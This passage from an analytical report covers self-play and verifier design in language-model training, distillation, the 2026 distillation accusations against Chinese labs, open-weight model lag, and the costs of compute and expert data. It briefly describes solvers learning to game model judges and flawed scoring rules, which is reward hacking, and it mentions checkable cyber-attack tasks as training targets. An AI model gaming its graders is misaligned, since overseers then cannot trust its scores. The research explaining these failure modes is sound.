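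Removing the Guide lowered the estimated limit only to 65.5 per cent, and the fit has an uncertainty of about 1.1 points. When the researchers also stopped showing the proposer unsolved problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from the original problems, which gave the proposer a target.

Self-play replaced human-written proofs in this experiment, but the run still depended on a lot of earlier work:

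- DeepSeek had already pretrained the model and then trained it extensively on Lean.
- Other researchers had assembled the problems, mostly by automatically translating a collection that runs from school to undergraduate mathematics.
- Two other proving models removed problems that were false or too easy. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then removed those it judged impossible, which cut a sample of 5,000 to 3,323.
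- OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 examples that taught the Guide to present its grades in the right format.
- The researchers read the generated problems during a long test run and revised the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

### When the model writes its own verifier

A proposer can also fail by writing the same problem repeatedly. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model design training environments as short programs, including the code that scores each attempt, and then learn to solve them. The model also wrote a hint for each environment. Part of its reward as a designer was the solver's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. This difference is large only if the task is possible but still too hard to do unaided. The rest of the reward depended on how close the solver's success rate was to a target of 40 to 60 per cent.

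In the main experiment, the designer also read passages from 15,000 human documents on mathematics and science. By the researchers' measure, 100 environments designed with the documents were as varied as 68 different ones, while 100 designed without them were only as varied as 4. At one stage, the model without the documents produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. As with model collapse in synthetic text, the remedy for this loss of variety was to keep adding human material.

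The full system raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on a fixed set of environments raised it to only 53.0, whether the environments were built by hand or written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model. With the full system, scores rose by an average of 13.2 points on the four categories of reasoning puzzle, the tests closest to the games the model practised on, but by only 2.9 points on the four tests of mathematics, science and programming. In a version whose designer received no training and had no memory of earlier environments, the model's average fell from 50.2 to 40.5.

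This approach still uses a verifier, but the model has to write it. Each game had to pass checks that its code was valid and would run, but a scoring rule that rewards the wrong behaviour can pass both checks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer cannot create environments more complex than its underlying model can express. They also do not prove that their reward produces the best sequence of tasks.

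### Tasks that a program cannot check

Some tasks, such as writing an essay or giving career advice, have no single right answer. Developers can use another language model as a judge, but the solver may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of writing better answers. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. The models chose the better answer 36 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Giving them written criteria raised this to between 64 and 84 per cent, which still leaves many errors for a solver to exploit.

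Huang and colleagues try to do without a judge. In G-Zero, a proposer writes a question and a hint, and the system measures how much the hint changes the solver's opinion of its own first answer:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)]

P is the probability that the solver assigns to each token. A high δ means that the solver gives its first answer a much lower probability when it has the hint, which suggests that the hint contained information the solver lacked. The proposer's reward rises with δ. The solver is then trained to prefer answers it wrote with hints to answers it wrote without them, but the system discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ because they can make training unstable.

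After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose only slightly, from 34.0 to 35.4 for the Qwen model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for the Llama model. Huang and colleagues also prove that the method can approach the best possible solver, but only for an idealised version with sufficiently varied questions. The guarantee weakens as more of the hinted answers are worse than the originals. The training loop doesn't check whether they are worse, and a convincing but false hint could make a correct first answer look unlikely.

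J-Zero keeps the judge and trains it alongside the other two roles. Chu and colleagues needed pairs of answers in which one was better for reasons independent of the judge's opinion. They assumed the solver's answer would usually beat the proposer's, since only the solver practises answering. They also assumed an answer built from solved sub-problems would beat one written in a single attempt.

With this training, a 4-billion-parameter model improved through all ten rounds. Its scores rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers or instructions, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. When the judge stayed fixed, progress levelled off after about three rounds, and the final scores were 52.7 and 16.4. The difference is good evidence that a fixed judge limits the solver, at least in small models.

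The assumptions about which answer was better were sometimes wrong. Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, to compare the pairs. In the first round, it chose the built-up answer in only 21 per cent of cases, and this share did not pass half until the fourth round. The judge also started as an existing reward model, already trained to score answers according to preferences, so "zero data" in the paper's title does not describe the whole system. Nobody has shown that the improvement lasts beyond ten rounds or occurs in solvers with more than 8 billion parameters. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, so people might not find the answers that much better.

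The wider literature shows the same pattern. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement is strongest where a formal verifier can check the result and weakest where a model relies on its own assessment. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss advances inside the leading companies.

### What self-play can teach, and to whom

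Mathematics and programming are the clearest cases. Lean can check a proof, and tests can check a program, though a program that passes may still contain errors. Some computer security tasks have the same advantages. A script can confirm that an input crashes a program, or that an attacker has read a protected file on a test machine, and a developer can reset the machine and repeat the attempt thousands of times. None of the language-model experiments above used such tasks, so the claim that this training would work on them is an inference from how easy they are to check. The inference does not extend to deceiving a particular employee or staying hidden in a well-defended company network, which are much harder to simulate accurately.

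Laboratory science is limited by the speed of physical experiments. Yu and colleagues note that feedback in scientific discovery is sparse and delayed, and that the right standard for judging a result may become clear only after many experiments. A laboratory running 100 experiments a day would need about 170 years to match the number of outputs that Bailey and colleagues' model produced. A developer could train a model to predict experimental results and let another model practise against it, but the predictions would be only as good as the experimental data behind them. Specialised scientific data therefore remains a barrier in biology and chemistry, even if self-play removes the need for worked examples in mathematics. The same applies to medicine, long-term planning and other work whose outcomes take months to appear.

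An actor with little computing power can use self-play if somebody else has published a good starting model. Bailey and colleagues' main run generated just over 6 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^19 operations to generate them. Training on all of them would take another 2.5 × 10^20. The total is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. The researchers used up to 64 graphics processors to generate text, up to 128 groups of ordinary processors to check proofs, and one server to train the model. Many universities and small companies could afford this.

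The computation required rises quickly as problems get harder. A solver that succeeds with probability p needs an average of 1/p attempts to find one correct answer, so at one success in a million it needs an average of a million attempts before it has anything to learn from. Large developers have an advantage because a stronger starting model needs fewer attempts and a larger computing budget allows more of them. The gains may also grow with the size of the model. Liu and colleagues found an average improvement of 5.2 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 8.1 for one with 30 billion. A small group can use self-play to make an open-weight model much better at one checkable skill, but it still depends on another developer for a model that can already solve some of the problems.

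## Building on another developer's model: few-shot learning, fine-tuning and distillation

A developer can build on somebody else's model by putting a few examples in its prompt, training it further on a small dataset, or training a model of its own on the other model's answers. These methods need little new data, from a handful of examples to a few billion tokens, but they also rely on all the data used to train the original model.

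### Examples in the prompt

In few-shot learning, the user shows a model what to do by typing worked examples before the request. OpenAI made the method famous in 2020 with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. A user might type three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern. The examples do not change the model's parameters, and the model retains nothing from them after the request. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly without examples and 71.2 per cent with several dozen.

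The examples raised the model's score by seven points, but the underlying ability came from pretraining on about 300 billion tokens. The examples mainly show the model which task the user wants and what an answer should look like. OpenAI also found that larger models improved more when given examples. Few-shot learning therefore freed users from collecting thousands of labelled examples for each new task, but it gave developers another reason to pretrain larger models.

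### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further, usually on a small set of good answers. Two experiments from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, showed that the set can be very small.

To build s1, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. They used Google's Gemini to generate the reasoning and answers. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Before training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students. Afterwards it solved 15, or 17 if the researchers made it continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped early. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 raised the score from 15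 to only 16.

For LIMO, Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 817 examples, and it reached 57.1 per cent on the same competition. An older Qwen model of the same size, which had learned much less mathematics in pretraining, got only about 10 per cent after training on the same examples. Ye and colleagues argue that the examples teach a model to use knowledge it already has, by writing out long chains of reasoning and checking them, so a model without the knowledge gains little.

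Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. Both s1 and LIMO also drew their examples from a much larger pool and relied on stronger models for at least some of the solutions, so they are partly distillation.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original 2015 method, the student learned to match the probability the teacher gave each possible answer. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal all those probabilities, so outsiders train on the text the teacher writes. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and regards this kind of distillation as just one form of synthetic data.

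The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on 800,000 examples produced with R1, or about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the students based on Qwen2.5 with their teacher:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
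|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, even the smallest student kept most of its teacher's score. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers, it scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 32-billion-parameter student did much better on AIME than s1 or LIMO, which started from a model of the same size and family, so a teacher can pass on more than those models learned from a thousand examples.

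Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations for one pass. Pretraining the same model on 18 trillion tokens took about 4,500 times as many. A university can afford to fine-tune the model but not to pretrain it.

| Case | Examples in the last step | Pretraining data behind the model | Help from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot | several dozen | 300 billion tokens | none |
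| s1 | 1,000 | 18 trillion tokens | Gemini wrote the reasoning |
| LIMO | 817 | 18 trillion tokens | DeepSeek-R1 and others wrote some solutions |
| R1's 32B student | 800,000 | 18 trillion tokens | R1, whose own base model had 14.8 trillion tokens |

R1's students show large savings on particular tests. The saving is smaller across a broad range of abilities, and the evidence there is poor. Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing answers preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation lets a developer get several times more from its compute, though probably not ten times more. It would be surprised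 if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

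| Company | Exchanges | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 78.5% | programming as an agent, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 20.5% | reasoning as an agent, programming, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.9% | reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its requests to that model. Anthropic concluded that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic sells Claude and campaigns for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

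Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax. That is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. He calls the effect on DeepSeek negligible. But if DeepSeek's exchanges were the same length, it would have collected 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which approaches the size of the set it used to distil R1. The number of exchanges is therefore not enough to show whether the effect was negligible, and how DeepSeek used them is unknown.

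The dispute grew in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so the accusation implied that Moonshot had trained a leading model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the charge political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

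Xian jokingly understated the time between the two launches. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Fable 5 launched 37 days before K3. That is still far too short to pretrain a model like K3, but a developer could collect Fable 5's answers in that time and use them late in post-training.

In September, three American agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and said that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3.

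They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the list is poor evidence of how it built the original versions.

China's government rejected the accusations. Its commerce ministry accused the US of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures after American officials raised the possibility of investigations and sanctions, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

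The US government has so far done less than it threatened. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding these firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October, the administration had listed no developer of open-weight models over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). That month, Anthropic reported further large-scale distillation attempts and made Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

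The government has been more active on chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if new restrictions cut it off from overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score and finds when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, which was 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

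Other measurements mostly give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months on its overall index between January and May 2026, a figure Patel cites in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested attacks on computer systems in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index for the same field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a result on visual reasoning, from photographs of half-built furniture.

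| Ability | Date | Delay in months | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | October 2025 | about 3 | Epoch AI |
| Overall | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Overall, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
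| Overall, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 6 | Raschka |

The measured delay depends heavily on the test. For Kimi K3, scaling01 found a delay of 1.2 to 1.6 months on a popular index that gives a lot of weight to short programming tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a delay of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the real delay.

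None of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed for K3 covered cyber attacks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) nevertheless presented K3's results as a sign of how fast the lead can shrink. It set them beside a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Barry's later measurement is within that range.

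Raschka's method also measures backwards from the follower's newest model, so it gives the smallest delay on the day of a release. Somebody preparing for a new ability needs to measure forward from the leader's release. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro, the first model in Raschka's comparison that clearly beats it, came out 148 days later, so the wait was up to five months, not two. Time spent privately testing a finished model gives the leader more warning but doesn't give outsiders any more.

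### More than efficiency gains can explain

Better methods alone should eventually let a follower catch up, and the delay formula estimates how long that takes. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and K2.5 a score of 148, well within the margin of error. It estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, 11 times as many as K2.5's 5.8 × 10^24. A follower with that much less compute should take 27 months to catch up if efficiency grows threefold a year, or 13 months if it grows tenfold. Moonshot took less than six months to come close to GPT-5, and about eight and a half to pass it with Kimi K2.6.

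Six months of efficiency gains would have made Moonshot's compute 1.7 to 3 times as effective. That leaves a factor of roughly four to seven unexplained, which is about the size of the gain that Epoch AI attributes to distillation.

The match may be a coincidence. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and compute predicts scores only loosely. xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as many operations as the estimate for GPT-5 and got a slightly lower score. Some of the factor of four to seven may reflect how well Moonshot's engineers used what they had. But efficiency gains of the usual size cannot by themselves produce delays this short, so followers are getting something from the leaders.

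### Whether that something is data

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that data is the main driver of AI progress, because followers catch up with leading developers within months. Anyone can collect a model's answers through its public interface, whereas training tricks and fine details of architecture stay inside the company. If those tricks were driving progress, Patel reasons, followers would find it harder to catch up.

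The weak point in this argument is the assumption that methods do not spread between developers. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a program within seven months that scored 80 per cent on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. Once developers know that something works, they know where to focus their effort. Researchers also change employers and talk to each other, and DeepSeek and others publish many of their methods.

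These transfers have limits too. Leaders can also hire from followers and read their papers, which cancels out part of the followers' benefit. Companies that copy still have to find out what works for them. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), for example, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

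Followers also have substantial compute, though less than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is one of the largest models any Chinese company has released, and querying Claude does not replace the compute needed to pretrain a model that large. Moonshot forecasts that losing overseas computing power would at least double the time between its releases, which suggests that it relies heavily on chips.

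Several researchers who build models think that distillation explains little. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by Millidge, calls it a convenient way to give a model some initial skill at reasoning before reinforcement learning produces most of that skill. In reinforcement learning the model has to train on its own attempts, so a teacher's answers are of little use. DeepSeek showed this early on by training a version of R1 from a base model without any examples of reasoning. This worked, though the result was less efficient and somewhat odd.

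Lambert agrees in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new field and needs a first set of good answers. The developer then goes through a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of the final performance. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have mattered for K3, which contradicts the American agencies. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, because its answers can be hard to fit into another model's training.

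Millidge and Lambert both work for organisations that distil other models, as most developers of open models do. But their account of the training process is more specific than the agencies' claim about a "core" strategy, and the agencies published no measurement of what the distilled data added. Sequoia Capital takes a position in between, arguing that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong base model into a leading one. On this view, distillation can explain much of a company's advantage over its rivals even if it contributes only a small part of its model's ability.

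Millidge's essay also gives a better argument for Patel's conclusion than Patel does. American companies pay experts for worked answers, which Millidge calls distilling from humans. Chinese companies get similar material more cheaply from American models, but could hire their own experts if they had to. On this view, data matters a great deal and distillation is only one way of getting it. An investor's essay, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, likewise predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories such as Moonshot and mildest for large technology companies with their own data.

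Fast catching-up is therefore weak evidence for Patel's claim, because it would also happen if progress came mainly from methods that leaked within months. How the lag varies between tasks is a little more informative. Open-weight models are closest on programming and agent tasks, the abilities that the accused companies were collecting from Claude, and further behind on private tests and visual reasoning. Training on distilled data would produce that pattern, but so would followers focusing their own reinforcement learning on the tasks that customers value and public benchmarks measure.

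A cleaner test would cut followers off from closed models without changing their access to compute. Anthropic's October measures are a small step in that direction, but K3.1 Pro came out only weeks later, too soon to show an effect. New chip restrictions at the same time would confound the comparison. Followers can also use open-weight teacher models, which are now good enough for much of this work and which no company can withdraw.

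### Whether a follower that copies can overtake

A student model can surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. A developer that is behind can combine the best answers of several teachers, discard the wrong ones with a verifier, and then use reinforcement learning to improve on all the teachers.

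Overtaking the leading company is harder, because it keeps improving its models. Epoch AI notes that even if a follower could instantly copy everything in the leader's newest public model, it would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. To get ahead, the follower would have to add improvements of its own worth more than the leader's progress over the whole delay. In spring 2026 that meant more than 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

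Leading developers can also withhold their best models, so that outsiders cannot train on their answers. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from it. If so, outsiders who train on Fable 5's answers are distilling a model that was itself distilled. If the trends of mid-2026 continue, scaling01 projects that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the index that favours short programming tasks, but would not overtake them on Epoch AI's index. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap may be widening, although his company would benefit from the impression that it is narrowing.

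Followers have already beaten the leaders in single fields. By Moonshot's own figures, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, and it led an independent web design contest. A follower with a few good specialists, a verifier and an open-weight model can focus entirely on one ability that the leaders have neglected. This takes far less compute than matching them at everything, and the follower does not need to have collected any of the text on which the model was pretrained.

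## How many developers can build a leading system

A developer that wants to build a leading general system, rather than one with a single strong skill, has to pretrain its own model. Public text for pretraining is easy to get, but a newcomer also needs computing power, skilled staff, data and training environments made by experts, and enough customers to pay for the next model. About a dozen companies have all of these, and all are American or Chinese.

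### Computing power and staff

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform 10^15 operations a second, achieves 40 per cent of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour. The run would then take about 350 million chip-hours and cost $700 million. OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so its whole fleet could complete the run in nine days. A newcomer with 10,000 rented H100s would need four years.

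Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year, which cuts the cost of repeating that run by about a third annually. But the cost of a leading run grows 3.5-fold a year, because developers use five times as many operations each year.

A developer pays for experiments and for serving customers as well as for the final training run. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research profile of the company. Anthropic has also signed leases and purchase agreements worth about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due in the year from September 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

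Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The computing power of all AI chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so these two companies are probably taking a rising share. Most AI compute still goes to other users, and a rich newcomer could try to outbid them. Building its own gigawatt-scale data centre instead would take about two years.

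AI companies spend less on staff than on compute, though they rarely publish their staff costs. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. That leaves $2.9 billion for salaries, data and everything else. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai also spent more than half of their budgets on compute.

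### What the paid experts produce

Experts write worked solutions, which show a model how a professional does a job from start to finish. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel mentions lawyers who write realistic securities filings and consultants who write sample market research. Some experts also explain their reasoning as they work. Developers use these examples to give a model the first successes that reinforcement learning needs.

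Experts also write rubrics, which are checklists for grading an answer. For a report on a company takeover, a lawyer might write a rubric that gives four points for spotting a contract that lets a major customer leave if the company's ownership changes, and takes off five for citing a clause that doesn't exist. Another model can apply the rubric to thousands of attempts. This lets developers extend reinforcement learning to work that no program can check, though model judges make many mistakes even with written criteria.

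A simulated task combines a rubric with software in which an AI agent can work. Deeptune, a start-up, builds copies of programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack so that agents can practise without damaging a real company's files. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of expert data, bought Deeptune in July 2026. Mercor's experts write the tasks and rubrics, and Deeptune builds the software around them (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*).

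Training on a purchased task takes a lot of computation. Patel writes that a model attempts every task hundreds to thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. So a developer with few chips gets less out of the same set of tasks than a developer with many.

Some suppliers use software to produce more data from each hour of experts' work. Snorkel AI used to sell labelling tools and now sells finished datasets. Its experts set standards and write rules, which software then applies to a large number of records. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) describes a project with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, to find patients with HER2-positive disease. Clinical specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93 per cent accurate. This method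 works when specialists can state what they look for, which is easier for a diagnosis in a medical file than for good legal judgement.

### What expert data costs

| Supplier | Latest revenue or orders | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion |
| Surge AI | over $1 billion a year | – |
| Snorkel AI | 18-fold growth in a year | over $3.5 billion |
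| A Chinese rival to Surge AI | $30 million in orders | $1 billion |

Mercor's half-year figure comes from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarises in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*. The valuation is from Riley (2026), *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, and the figures for the Chinese company are from The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. The $2 billion often given as the size of Mercor's business is its June revenue multiplied by twelve. Its actual revenue for the half-year was less than a third of that, but already more than its revenue for all of 2025.

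Companies that develop foundation models paid Mercor about $560 million, or 91 per cent of the $614 million. In the same six months, Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Even if Anthropic had made all of those payments to Mercor, they would have equalled 6 per cent of its spending on compute and infrastructure.

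Anthropic also buys from other suppliers, so that comparison doesn't set an upper limit on its total data spending. The result is similar for training environments, though. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on them in the year from September 2025, roughly 5 per cent of the $21 billion or so that its compute cost for the following twelve months. No leading laboratory publishes its data budget, but a reasonable guess is that the leaders spend between 5 and 20 per cent as much on expert data as on compute.

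The burden is heavier for a smaller developer, because a rubric costs the same whether the buyer trains a small model or a huge one. Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts. If 300 experts each worked 100 hours at $100 an hour, their pay would come to $3 million. Mercor pays its experts about two thirds of its revenue, so a customer would pay around $4.5 million.

At that price, many start-ups could afford one skill. But the United States has more than 800 occupations (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*), and buying just one skill for each would cost $3.6 billion. The hours and pay rate used here are invented, and some skills overlap. Even with fairly large changes to either number, though, one skill would still cost far less than all of them, which favours a small group that wants a single ability over one that wants a general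 system.

Competition among suppliers won't make expert data much cheaper. Mercor's gross margin was 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so a rival with the same costs and no profit could undercut it by only a third. Larger savings would require experts to accept less money or models to do more of the experts' work. Mercor expects its margin to rise to 56 per cent by 2030.

### Whether everyone can buy the same data

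Developers can buy expert data, unlike a bank's payment records. Foody, who co-founded and runs Mercor, says that large technology companies, developers of open models, application companies and the Fortune 500 are adopting what Mercor built for the leading laboratories. Newer laboratories such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab are already customers, according to 茄子. Mercor also advertises off-the-shelf datasets, which several buyers can use.

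Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek customers that include Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If it succeeds, an American company would be selling expert data to Chinese developers while American export controls on chips left them short of compute. Those developers can also hire their own experts or, for less money, collect answers from a stronger model.

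Know-how also spreads through suppliers. Foody writes that Mercor uses what it learns from laboratories to improve its work for other businesses, and vice versa. Lazarus reports that in March 2026 hackers took an estimated four terabytes of Mercor's data, including records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta sets up reinforcement learning, and that the group that claimed responsibility offered the data for sale. A laboratory that buys from a shared supplier therefore depends on that supplier's security as well as its own.

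Foody told Lazarus in July that every frontier laboratory had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach. That is hard to reconcile with a Wired report, cited by 茄子, that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July.

Buyers still keep some of what they pay for to themselves, since a laboratory that commissions new tasks can demand exclusive use of them. To choose those tasks, it has to know where its own model fails, so a newcomer could buy last year's dataset and still not know which one to order next. An investor whom Riley quotes says the leading laboratories have been the main buyers so far. Mercor forecasts that start-ups and large ordinary companies will bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, but it made that forecast while raising money.

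On balance, this barrier is much weaker than private data was thought to be. It keeps out developers that cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but does little to stop a rich company or a state.

### Records of how people use a model

Every conversation with a chatbot is a possible training example, and a coding agent's records are more useful because they often show whether the code worked. Newcomers have no users to collect this data from, and data suppliers don't sell other companies' conversations. This argument resembles the one Kai-Fu Lee made about payment records.

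A developer does not need the most users to build a leading model. In September 2026, Anthropic's best model was about level with OpenAI's, although Anthropic had far fewer users. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users, while Anthropic had about 40 million smaller customers and 11,900 large ones, according to Sacra.

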